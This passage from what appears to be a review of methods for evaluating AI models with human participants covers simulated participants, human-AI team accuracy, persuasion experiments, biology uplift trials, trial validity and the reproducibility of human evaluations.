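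Participants received a flat $70 for up to five hours of questions, so they earned nothing extra for concentrating to the end. Li and colleagues acknowledge that much larger groups might give more meaningful results. The clearest finding from the present groups is the large gap in self-awareness, where even the lowest-scoring human group was 50.6% above the median model.

### From higher scores to similar behaviour

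Many experiments use tasks that have no correct answer. In an economic game, for example, a participant might decide how much of $10 to share with a stranger. Researchers who give such a game to a model usually want to know whether it chooses as people do. If it does, they might use it as a simulated participant, an AI model prompted to answer a study as a person would. In an early and well-known study, Mei and colleagues (2024) compared the choices of ChatGPT versions with those of human players in classic economic games.

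A model that makes plausible choices in a few games can still be a poor substitute for human participants, because experimenters mostly want to know how behaviour changes between conditions, and a simulation has to reproduce those changes. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this by rebuilding 12 published studies as programs that an AI model can take part in. The studies date from 1946 to 2007, cover thinking errors, strategic games and social psychology, and together contain more than 6,000 trials. One tested the false consensus effect, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their choices.

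The researchers tested ten models, each with four prompts. The first gave no information about the participant, and the second included an instruction to act as a human participant. The third added details such as age and occupation, and the fourth added a life story. The researchers simulated as many participants as the original study had, then applied that study's statistical analysis to the answers.

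### Two measures of agreement

The first measure captures whether the simulated and human data support the same conclusion about an effect's existence. For each statistical test, the researchers calculate how much better the data fit a real effect than no effect. They convert this ratio, Λ, into a probability that the effect exists:

π = Λ / (1 + Λ)

With π_h for the human data and π_a for the simulated data, the basic agreement score is

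π_h π_a + (1 − π_h)(1 − π_a)

This is the probability that both point to an effect plus the probability that both point to none. If the human data make an effect 99% likely and the simulated data make it 20% likely, the score is

0.99 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.80 ≈ 0.21

This score barely changes between p-values of .049 and .051, which a simple comparison would treat as opposite results. The full version also accounts for direction, so a simulation that produces a strong effect in the wrong direction scores close to zero.

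The second measure compares the sizes of the effects. It multiplies the correlation between human and simulated effects, ρ, by a factor that falls when the simulated effects have the wrong average or spread:

ρ × 2σ_a σ_h / (σ_a² + σ_h² + (μ_a − μ_h)²)

Here μ is the average effect and σ is the standard deviation of the effects. Suppose three experiments produce effects of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 in people. If a simulation gives 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect but the score is only 0.03, because every effect is ten times too large. If it gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the average is right but the score is −1, because the order is reversed.

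On the first measure, where 1 is perfect agreement, the best score was 0.53, from Google's Gemini 3 Flash with the prompt that included personal details. On the second, the best was 0.265, from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 with the instruction to act as a participant. Liu and colleagues estimate that repeating the studies with people would score about 0.93 on the second measure, because chance would keep the effects from matching exactly. The best simulation scored less than a third of that realistic maximum.

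The models' main weakness was in distinguishing experiments that had strongly affected people from those that had affected them only a little. Some simulations got the overall scale of the effects about right, but the correlation ρ was never above 0.31. On individual tests, the models tended either to reproduce the human result closely or to miss it almost completely.

Adding personal details to the prompts raised agreement on conclusions for 9 of the 10 models, but the statistical evidence was weak (p = .049). Adding a life story did not consistently raise agreement further, and mixing answers from all ten models lowered it.

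Liu and colleagues also found that larger models weren't reliably better. But many of the models they tested were small or fast versions, such as GPT-5 Nano and Grok 4.1 Fast. None was among the strongest models of late 2026. The results are good evidence against using these models as participants, but weaker evidence about what newer ones can do.

### What a matching average can hide

Suppose half of all people rate a policy 20 out of 100 and the other half rate it 80. If every simulated participant rates it 50, the averages match, although no person gave that answer. A researcher who relied on the simulation would conclude that the public was lukewarm when it was divided.

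Too little variety in simulated responses also distorts experiments. Suppose a message raises ratings by 5 points among both people and simulated participants. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations. If the simulated ratings have a standard deviation of only 5, the same effect is 1 standard deviation. A researcher who planned a study from the simulation would recruit far too few people.

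Making a model's answers more random isn't a reliable remedy. Liu and colleagues varied one model's temperature, a setting that controls this randomness, and found no consistent improvement. People differ in age, experience and values, and these stable differences affect many of a person's answers together. Adding randomness to each answer doesn't link a model's answers in this way.

The studies may also be in the models' training data. The false consensus effect, for instance, appears in many textbooks, and a model that recognises the experiment can give the expected answers without simulating anyone. Liu and colleagues argue that memorisation doesn't explain their results, because the scores were low and memorisation should have raised them. Agreement was lowest for the well-known strategic games, at 0.34 compared with 0.46 for social psychology. Rewording the tasks and removing identifying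 details changed the scores by at most 5.2 percentage points.

This argument works for the failures, but it would be weaker if a future model did well. A high score on famous experiments could come from memory, so it wouldn't show that the model can predict the results of new ones. A stronger test would use completed but unpublished studies, whose results can't be in the training data.

### Can simulated participants replace people?

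A simulated participant also has to remain the same person throughout a study. In *PICON*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) tested this by interviewing 63 real people and eight groups of ten simulated ones. Each interview had 50 questions, many of them follow-ups to earlier answers, and then repeated the ten opening questions. AI models asked the questions, checked some claims on the web and looked for contradictions.

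The scores covered whether people contradicted themselves, whether their claims fitted known facts, and whether they gave the same answers when asked again. Evasive answers lowered the scores, so a simulated person couldn't do well by refusing to say anything specific. No simulated group matched the real people's combined score.

Kim and colleagues avoided crowdsourcing sites because participants there might use AI or make little effort. Instead, they asked participants to recruit people they knew. This probably kept AI-written answers out of the human baseline, but people recruited by an acquaintance may be more careful than paid strangers. The gap between simulated people and ordinary crowdsourcing participants could therefore be smaller than the one the study measured.

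Simulated participants can still help researchers find broken links, confusing instructions or questions that the software skips before a study begins. Using them to choose which of several messages to test on people is riskier, because it requires predicting which effects will be larger, and the models in HumanStudy-Bench were weakest at this.

Another risk is that researchers can add simulated participants almost for free, which lets them make nearly any quirk of the model look like a firm result. An effect of 0.05 standard deviations is far from statistically significant with 100 participants per group, but highly significant with 10,000. Adding simulated participants gives a more precise estimate of how the model behaves, but doesn't bring that estimate closer to how people behave. Liu and colleagues kept to the original sample sizes partly for this reason.

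Replacing human participants with simulated ones is riskiest in studies of AI systems. If a simulated participant rates a chatbot's advice, one model is judging another, and a high rating may reflect habits the models share rather than what people would think. Arena found a bias of this kind in LLM judges, which favoured their own answers. It is even harder to simulate whether advice helps someone make a better decision, because that depends on what the person already knows, misunderstands or ignores.

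## Does a model's own score predict what people achieve with it?

A benchmark gives a model a complete question and scores the answer. People who use the same model have to decide what to ask, judge the reply and choose whether to act on it, and they can make mistakes at each step. Some researchers therefore test people with and without a model's help. In two large online trials that also tested the models alone, the models' own scores poorly predicted their users' results.

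### Two ways to measure the gain

A complete design has three conditions: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. If H, A and T are the shares of correct answers in these conditions, there are two gains to calculate:

gain over people alone = T − H

gain over the better of the two = T − max(H, A)

Suppose people working alone answer 60% of questions correctly, the model alone answers 85%, and people using the model answer 75%. Using the model raises people's scores by 75 − 60 = 15 points. But they still score 85 − 75 = 10 points below the better of the two working alone, which here is the model, so they would have scored higher by copying its answers.

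Which gain matters depends on the decision. A health service considering a chatbot for patients needs to know the gain over people alone, because patients will decide for themselves either way. An employer who could let the model do the job unsupervised needs to know the gain over the better of the person alone and the model alone, which shows whether adding a person improves the result.

A team can in principle beat both of its members. If the person and the model in this example make their mistakes independently, at least one of them is right on

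1 − 0.40 × 0.15 = 94%

of the questions. To reach 94%, the person would have to recognise the right answer whenever the two disagreed, which is hard for someone who needed help in the first place.

### ChatBench

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested all three conditions on 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used benchmark, covering mathematics at three levels, physics and moral judgement. The researchers recruited 650 people through Prolific for the main study and randomly assigned each of them to OpenAI's GPT-4o or to Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model from Meta. Participants answered three questions alone and nine with the chatbot, and earned $5 plus 10 cents for each correct answer. Some could use the chatbot immediately, while others had to try each question themselves first. The researchers also gave every question to each model 50 times.

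These are the results for people who could use the chatbot at once:

| Model and subject | People alone | Model alone | People with model | Gain over people alone | Gain over the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, elementary maths | 78% | 99% | 92% | +14 | −7 |
| GPT-4o, high-school maths | 41% | 85% | 70% | +29 | −15 |
| GPT-4o, college maths | 28% | 73% | 52% | +24 | −21 |
| GPT-4o, physics | 55% | 97% | 84% | +29 | −13 |
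| GPT-4o, moral judgement | 73% | 72% | 79% | +6 | +6 |
| Llama, elementary maths | 81% | 88% | 86% | +5 | −2 |
| Llama, high-school maths | 45% | 64% | 62% | +17 | −2 |
| Llama, college maths | 40% | 41% | 46% | +6 | +5 |
| Llama, physics | 46% | 62% | 67% | +21 | +5 |
| Llama, moral judgement | 79% | 49% | 72% | −7 | −7 |

GPT-4o clearly helped people with mathematics and physics, but people using it still did worse than GPT-4o alone. None of the positive figures in the last column is statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that any of these teams did better than both the person and the model working alone.

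GPT-4o's average lead over Llama also shrank when people used the models. It was 25 percentage points when the models worked alone, 9 points when people used them from the start, and 5 points when people tried the questions on their own first. A company that chose between the models on benchmark scores would overestimate how much more its users would gain from GPT-4o.

The model's scores were also poor predictors of which questions people would get right. Across questions, the correlation between the model's accuracy and its users' accuracy was about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculated that it would have been at least 0.88 if the two had differed only by chance.

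A model's own score can depend on how it has to answer. On high-school mathematics, GPT-4o scored 49% when it had to reply with a single letter, as some leaderboards require, and 85% when it could write freely. Its users scored 70%, far from both scores. Across all subjects and both models, single-letter scores differed from users' accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points, and free-text scores by 10.

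### Where the help gets lost

When users did worse than GPT-4o alone in a study by Chang and colleagues, it was more often because the model had not given them the right answer than because they had ignored it. The researchers examined more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer, although GPT-4o alone had answered the same question correctly all 50 times. The model gave the user the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%.

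The users' messages were a likely cause. In 69% of these conversations, the first real message wasn't a close restatement of the question. People often asked something related but ambiguous, such as a mathematics problem with necessary information left out. Chang and colleagues had another copy of GPT-4o classify the conversations, so the percentages may contain errors.

The study's design probably made this problem worse, because participants couldn't copy and paste the question. The researchers prevented this to discourage the use of outside tools and to imitate someone who has a question in mind but not written down. A student with a digital worksheet could paste in the full text and might get results closer to the model's own. ChatBench's results therefore apply better to questions that people have to put into words themselves.

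The people who tried each question first provide another way to look at the gain. With the chatbot's help, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers but abandoned 10% of their right ones. If these rates applied to everyone, the gain for a person who gets a share *h* of the questions right alone would be

0.54(1 − *h*) − 0.10*h*

The gain is 22 points for someone who gets half the questions right and zero for someone who gets 84% right. The rates probably vary with the difficulty of the question and the skill of the user, so 84% isn't a real threshold. But the formula shows why a model that helps beginners may not help people who are already good at the task.

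Bean and colleagues found a much larger gap in medicine. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), they gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what the cause might be and what kind of care to seek. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

| Condition | Named a relevant medical condition | Chose the right level of care |
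|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |
| Control group | At least as good as people with a model | At least as good as people with a model |

In the medical trial, people using a model didn't even do better than people without one. ChatBench's questions contained everything needed to answer them and listed the possible answers. Users in the medical trial had to decide which symptoms to mention and then pick out the right suggestion from the conversation, and a model's high score on a medical exam doesn't show how well they can do either.

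Trials like these are expensive, so Chang and colleagues tested whether a model could simulate the user. Without special training, the simulated user made too few mistakes, and its results greatly overestimated how well people would do. They then trained it on real conversations covering 60% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The correlation between simulated and real users' accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.63 for GPT-4o and from 0.39 to 0.65 for Llama. For Llama, however, the model's own free-text score already had a correlation of 0.61 with real users' accuracy, so simulating conversations improved the correlation only slightly.

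### A model in place of a colleague

In many jobs, the alternative to working with a model is working with another person. Ju and Aral compared the two in *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), the advertising study they ran on an earlier version of Pairit. They randomly assigned 2,234 Prolific participants to a human or an AI partner, and later tested the advertisements in a live market. People with an AI partner each produced more advertisements and wrote better text, while pairs of people made better images.

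"More each" can mislead, because a pair of people has twice as many workers as a person with a model. If two people make ten advertisements together and a person with a model makes seven, the human pair produces more per team, but the person with the model produces more per worker (seven against five). An employer who pays by the hour would care about output per worker, while one who needs a single excellent campaign might not care about either figure.

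The study can't measure either of the gains defined above, because it compared two kinds of team and had no condition in which people or models worked alone. Its strength is the final test in a live market, which shows how people respond to an advertisement when nobody has asked for their opinion. Most online experiments rely on raters to judge the work. The live comparison is still imperfect, because advertising systems may show two advertisements to different kinds of people, so a difference in clicks can come from the audience rather than the advertisements.

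Ju and Aral also randomly varied the AI partners' personalities by changing their instructions. The underlying model's benchmark score would be the same for all of these partners, although they might work very differently with the same person.

### Persuasion

Persuasiveness can't be checked against an answer key, so researchers can measure it only by its effect on people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four preregistered experiments totaling 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

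In the experiments on attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or a model that tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes in the first experiment. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how much further each kind of persuader moved people than the control conversation did:

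| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary Prolific members | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
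| AI models in the first two studies | Instructions to persuade with information | 13.9 |

The humans had unusually good conditions for such a comparison. The debaters chose the issues, and the best persuaders in each skilled group could win up to £1,000. The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Coaching reduced the AI's lead over them from 6.0 to 4.1 points, although the debaters' own improvement of 1.0 point could be due to chance.

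No individual persuader's estimated effect exceeded the models' average, and the highest was 9.9 points. Comparing individuals with the models' average avoids the flaw in the AwarenessBench study, which compared the best model with the average person. But the statistical method pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, so an exceptional persuader with few conversations would be hard to spot. An analysis without this adjustment also found no more people ahead of the models than would be expected by chance.

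When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Without those limits, the models averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. A typing delay, which Deliberate Lab uses to keep fast models from dominating a group, may therefore change a study's main result. The researchers limited length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

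The researchers think the decisive factor was the number of checkable claims, which fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12 under the limits. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, this number explained 89% of the differences in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Participants were also poor at detecting falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of claims that were inaccurate. A model's score on a test of factual accuracy would therefore predict little about how persuasive it is. The evidence about claims is weaker than the evidence about the limits, because the researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims by itself.

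The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control conversation, the model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Giving away part of a small bonus is easier than setting up a monthly payment, so the result is limited evidence about ordinary fundraising. The canvassers also had to type, so the experiment doesn't show how they would compare with a model if they could talk to people face to face.

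Most of the effect on attitudes faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same proposals five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Neither group of fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. A study that stopped after the conversation would have shown who persuades better but greatly overstated the long-term change in people's views.

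### Skills that a browser can't test

Online experiments suit studying persuasion by text because it happens entirely on a screen. They are less suited to studying physical work, which matters for one of the main safety questions about AI, whether it helps untrained people do dangerous biology. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more people can do with a model than without it.

LLMs can greatly improve novices' performance on tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and solved computer-based tasks with or without LLMs. LLM access raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. The study also describes novices with LLMs as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio. On long written answers about virology, novices with and without LLMs had similar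 scores.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied this question in a laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants worked without guidance on tasks that modelled the steps of producing a virus. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the usual safety filters.

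Of the 77 people with LLMs, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The success rate with LLMs was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with LLMs either cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues then combined the evidence from all the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned, and estimated that LLMs multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 monitored steps, people with LLMs also reached the step more often than people without them. The trial is decent evidence against a very large benefit from those models for such users, but it can't distinguish a modest benefit from none.

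Participants in the laboratory had to handle equipment, keep cells free of contamination and judge by eye whether the cells were healthy, none of which an online study tests. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, which suggests that watching someone perform a procedure taught them things that text didn't. Over time, participants with LLMs became less convinced that the models helped, while those without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. Surveying only the participants without LLMs would have given too favourable a view of the models.

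The contrast between the two biology studies shows that a large gain on on-screen tasks can't replace a laboratory test. But it doesn't isolate the effect of working in a laboratory, because the studies also differed in their tasks and success criteria.

### Small trials and rare successes

Laboratory trials are hard to make large enough. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them, but the actual rates were far lower. With a base rate of 6.6%, a trial would need about 320 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Supervising 640 people in a laboratory for eight weeks would be a very large project, though short online surveys routinely recruit that many.

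*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues from a pilot that uplift studies should give up on statistical tests and instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do. Description can reveal why people fail, and Hong and colleagues learned a lot from conversation logs and participants' partial progress. But without a comparison between groups, researchers can't tell whether a participant succeeded because of the model or would have succeeded anyway. McCaslin and colleagues make the more modest request that researchers state clearly what a small study does and doesn't have the power to show.

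### What can go wrong in a trial of AI help

Larger samples don't fix a biased comparison. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists dozens of threats to the validity of trials of AI assistance. Several are hard to avoid when almost everyone can use a chatbot.

People in the control group sometimes use AI anyway. They may open a chatbot at home after the session, or see AI-written summaries in a search engine without looking for them. McCaslin and colleagues add that participants who know each other can pass on what a model told them. Hong and colleagues blocked LLMs and AI search summaries on the devices and the network, and banned homework. Four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported occasional AI use, but leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

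The guidelines recommend comparing people by the group they were assigned to, whatever they then did. This keeps the groups comparable but underestimates the effect of AI use when some people ignore their assignment. Researchers can estimate that effect separately:

effect of use = difference between groups / (share using AI in the AI group − share using AI in the control group)

If the AI group scores 12 points higher than the control group, and 90% of the AI group and 30% of the control group use AI, the estimated effect of using AI is 12 / (0.9 − 0.3) = 20 points. This estimate applies to people whose AI use depends on their assigned group, and it requires that assignment affect scores only through AI use. That assumption fails if people in the control group put in less effort because they are disappointed not to get the chatbot.

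Leaving out people who didn't follow the plan can bias a trial's results. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 68.8% of the LLM group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant (p = .025). The second comparison is weaker evidence despite its smaller p-value, because uneven dropout between the groups may have biased it.

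Participants also learn during a study. If both groups improve equally with practice, the difference between them stays the same, unless the task becomes so easy that nearly everyone succeeds. Practice is a bigger problem when everyone works alone first and with AI later, because it may account for some of the apparent benefit of AI. ChatBench used this order, although its participants answered only three questions before they got the chatbot. People can also get better at using the AI itself, which a short session would miss. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of LLM training before random assignment, so the training couldn't account for a difference between the groups.

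Some people may refuse to work without AI. Hong and colleagues, like most researchers who run randomised trials, had to exclude anyone who wouldn't accept random assignment. Suppose a population is half regular AI users, who would gain 30 points from a model, and half other people, who would gain 10, for an average of 20. If half of the regular users refuse to take part, regular users make up only a third of the sample, and the measured gain falls to about 17. The trial would be internally valid, but it would underestimate the benefit in the population.

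Participants can also react to their assignment. According to the guidelines, members of the control group may get discouraged and try less, which makes AI look more useful. They may also try harder to prove they don't need it, which makes it look less useful. Participants will know whether they have a chatbot, but researchers can hide this from the people who mark the work, as Hong and colleagues did by mixing the two groups' samples before testing them.

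Finally, the models may be outdated when the results appear. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, when the newest model their participants had used was six months old. The models also changed during the trial, because the researchers added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in its last weeks. The guidelines recommend fixing the model version, which makes clear what the trial tested. Adding new models is closer to ordinary use, but the result then applies to a mix of models.

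How long a finding holds as models improve depends on its cause. In ChatBench, GPT-4o often failed because users gave it an incomplete question. A model that knows more mathematics may fail in the same way, but one that asks for the missing number might not. The gap between a model's own score and what people achieve with it could therefore change considerably with newer models, and only another trial with people would show by how much.

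## Can the results be reproduced?

A new trial can use new participants, a new model or both. Repeating the trial with new participants but the same model and materials shows whether the result depended on who happened to take part. Repeating it with a new model shows whether the finding extends to other systems, so a different result wouldn't mean the original was wrong. Researchers can also rerun the analysis on the original data, which checks only whether the published numbers follow from the recorded answers.

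Exact agreement is rare even in work that depends mostly on software. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) describes a review of 34 attempts to repeat language-processing research under the original conditions. In those attempts, 14.03% of the values matched the originals exactly and 59.2% were worse, which fits a tendency to publish the luckier runs.

Researchers also can't repeat a study on a hosted AI model if the company that runs the model has withdrawn it. OpenAI retired GPT-4.5 before Jones and Bergen could repeat their Turing test with longer games. The only systems they could compare across both experiments were LLaMa-3.1-405B, whose weights anyone can download, and the chatbot ELIZA.

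### What can change between two studies

A developer can update a chatbot's model, rewrite the hidden system instructions that precede every conversation, or adjust the sampling settings that control how much its answers vary, all without changing the chatbot's name. Other parts of the study can change too.

| What can change | Why it matters | What researchers can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 after the Turing test | A dated model version or downloadable weights |
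| System instructions | A persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73% | The full text of the instructions |
| Sampling settings | The same question can produce more or less varied answers | The settings for every request |
| Interface | Limits on length and speed removed AI's lead over coached debaters | The study software and its configuration |
| Participant pool | Undergraduates identified models better than Prolific members did | Recruitment dates, filters and pay |
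| Exclusion rules | Removing suspected AI answers cut one Mechanical Turk average from 2.33 to 1.22 | The raw data and the code that applies the rules |

Published reports often leave out such details. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined more than 100,000 benchmark results for 5,816 models. At least one basic detail, such as the temperature or the prompt template, was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Unlike these tests, a study with human participants also needs a record of the interface and recruitment, so more details can be missing from its report.

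### Repeating human evaluations of text

The ReproHum project has coordinated laboratories in several countries to repeat published experiments in which people judged computer-generated text. According to *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023), only 13% of papers had enough obtainable information and low enough barriers to reproduction for the project to consider them. The team found flaws in all but one of the experiments it selected. Reiter (2023) writes in *Unresponsive Authors and Experimental Flaws* that most researchers could not or would not provide detailed information. The experiments that ReproHum did repeat were therefore unusually well documented, and a random sample would probably be harder to reproduce.

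One early repeat study, *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023), tested software that finds missing or added content in translations. It used the same data, interface and guidelines as the original study, but only for translation between English and German. The main claims held up, although some results differed.

*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight further repeats of six experiments. Participants judged text that already existed, so changes in a model couldn't affect the results. The researchers compared studies using a coefficient of variation corrected for small samples. For two studies, this is almost the same as the difference between their scores as a percentage of the average, with scores measured on a scale that starts at zero. They call a value up to about 10 good, one between 10 and about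 30 medium, and anything higher poor.

| What people judged | Evaluators (original / repeats) | Variation | Agreement on which system was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| How informative summaries were | 7 / 7 | 1.1 | All 6 pairs of systems |
| Which text was closest in meaning to the original | Unknown / 120 / 120 | 4.1 | All 6 pairs in both repeats |
| How readable questions and answers were | 5 / 5 | 25.9 | All 3 pairs |
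| Whether rewritten sentences kept their meaning | 6 / 6 | 29.9 | 6 of 15 pairs |
| Overall quality of summaries | 4 / 4 / 4 | 33.9 | One repeat agreed and the other reversed the order |
| Whether scientific definitions contained errors | 2 / 2 | 58.7 | 1 of 3 pairs |

Whether a result has been reproduced depends partly on what the original study claimed. In the readability experiment, the new evaluators gave every system lower marks, but the order of the systems stayed the same. The main system's average fell from 4.71 to 3.85 out of 5. The new ratings supported the claim that this system wrote more readable text than its competitor, but they did not reproduce its original score.

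When the experiment on scientific definitions was repeated, even the order of the systems changed. The two original evaluators found errors in 16% of one system's definitions and 67% of another's. The two new evaluators found errors in 57% and 54%. With only two evaluators in each study, one unusually strict or careless person could have caused much of the difference.

Belz and colleagues also gave this task to LLMs, whose answers agreed with the original ranking. The researchers think this makes the original result more likely to be right, but they stress that it doesn't show the repeat was badly done. The agreement is weak evidence because the models may share a bias with one pair of evaluators. In the experiment on rewritten sentences, the LLMs' answers didn't show which study was closer to the truth.

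Belz and colleagues' table for 2023 to 2025 covers 26 repeated measures. With cut-offs for variation at exactly 10 and 30, eight had good reproducibility, 13 medium and five poor. Measures with more evaluators and only a few possible answers tended to be more reproducible. Comparisons between texts had an average variation of 16.35, against 23.06 for direct ratings. One likely reason is that a strict group of evaluators rates everything lower but can still choose the same text as the better one. The experiments differed in many other ways, though, so the averages don't prove that switching to comparisons would make a given study more reproducible.

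A large crowd didn't guarantee agreement either. In one set of studies, each with 131 to 167 evaluators, people counted how many facts in a text the source data supported and how many it contradicted. The variation was 11.9 for supported facts and 84.8 for contradicted ones. Part of this gap may arise because, if contradictions are rare, a small difference in the count is large relative to the average.

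ReproHum's laboratories first tried to copy every detail of the original experiments. They later abandoned this as infeasible and argued that an evaluation should be robust to minor differences. This standard is fair for findings meant to apply outside one laboratory, but it makes a failed repeat harder to explain.

There still seem to be few independent repeats of studies in which people talk to a model, and some are small. Qu and colleagues' repeat of the ChatGPT writing experiment had only 31 writers. Jones and Bergen's repeat was larger, but it tested their own earlier finding, so it doesn't show whether another laboratory would get the same result.

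### Why more people can't make up for few prompts

Participants in a study of AI models are a sample of people, and the prompts are a sample of the things people might ask. Suppose *n* people each rate one answer from a model, and the researchers divide them evenly among *k* prompts. If σ_P² is the variance between people and σ_Q² the variance between prompts, the standard error of the average rating is

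√(σ_P²/*n* + σ_Q²/*k*)

The calculations below use a variance of 1 for people and 0.04 for prompts, so people differ far more than prompts do:

| People | Prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.071 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 0.067 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.055 |
| 500 | 20 | 0.063 |

With ten prompts, doubling the number of people barely improves precision. Even an unlimited number of people would reduce the standard error only to 0.063, and 500 people can match that with 20 prompts.

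A study with 1,000 people and a single prompt has a standard error of 0.202. If the researchers ignore the variation between prompts, they will report √(1/1,000) = 0.032, and their confidence interval will be about six times too narrow for a claim about prompts in general.

Reusing the same prompts can also make a repeat look more successful than it is. With 1,000 new people, the two studies' averages would typically differ by about 0.045 if the repeat used the same ten prompts, and by about 0.1 if it used ten new ones. The closer agreement with the same prompts doesn't mean the average is closer to the truth, because both studies share whatever was unusual about those prompts.

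The formula treats the prompts as a random sample of the situations researchers care about. If a company only wants to know how people rate its answers to ten particular questions, variation between prompts doesn't matter. If two models answer the same prompts, the relevant variation is how much the gap between the models changes from prompt to prompt. The same reasoning applies to tasks. Batista and Griffiths had 557 participants but used only one hidden rule, so adding participants couldn't have shown whether the chatbot would mislead people as much on other problems. Conlon and Schwardmann's 30 tasks are a better basis for a general claim about decisions.

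### What can researchers preserve?

Preregistration records the original plan but doesn't ensure that the model stays available. Saved data and code let others rerun the analysis, and saved transcripts let new people rate the same answers. Repeating a live conversation requires the model itself, because a new participant will type something different and need a reply.

Researchers can avoid unnoticed updates by using a fixed model version, but only until the provider retires it. Downloaded weights last longer, though they limit researchers to models that may differ from the ones most people use. A study can test a downloadable model alongside a popular hosted one, so that later researchers still have a model to compare with if the hosted one is no longer available.

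A shared configuration file, such as Pairit's, preserves the order of the pages and the rules for assigning participants. Sharing study materials is becoming more common. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the proportion of papers sharing their interview protocols at CHI, a major conference on human-computer interaction, rose from 2% in 2017 to 25% in 2022. Some researchers have reasons not to share. Westwood, for example, withheld his survey agent's code to keep it from fraudsters.

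Liu and colleagues want to turn older studies into programs that others can run. Their software uses an LLM to extract details of the materials, participants, procedure, responses and analysis from a paper and its supplementary files. It links each detail to its source and flags anything missing or contradictory. Once a researcher has corrected and approved the resulting description, the software writes the program.

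The program needs only two commands to interact with participants. "Show" presents information, and "Ask" collects an answer. Ordinary Python code handles the rest, such as assigning conditions or calculating a group's result. For example, in each round of a four-round guessing game, the program collects a number from everyone, calculates the result and shows it to the group.

Twelve social scientists tried the software on studies they knew well. It flagged 98 points for them to check, between 4 and 15 per study, and reviewing each study took about 20 minutes. In one case, it found that the rating scale described in the paper's methods section didn't match the one used in the experiment. But some flags reflected the software's limits. In a test on an older study, it couldn't read two values in a scanned table, so it marked them as missing instead of inventing plausible numbers.

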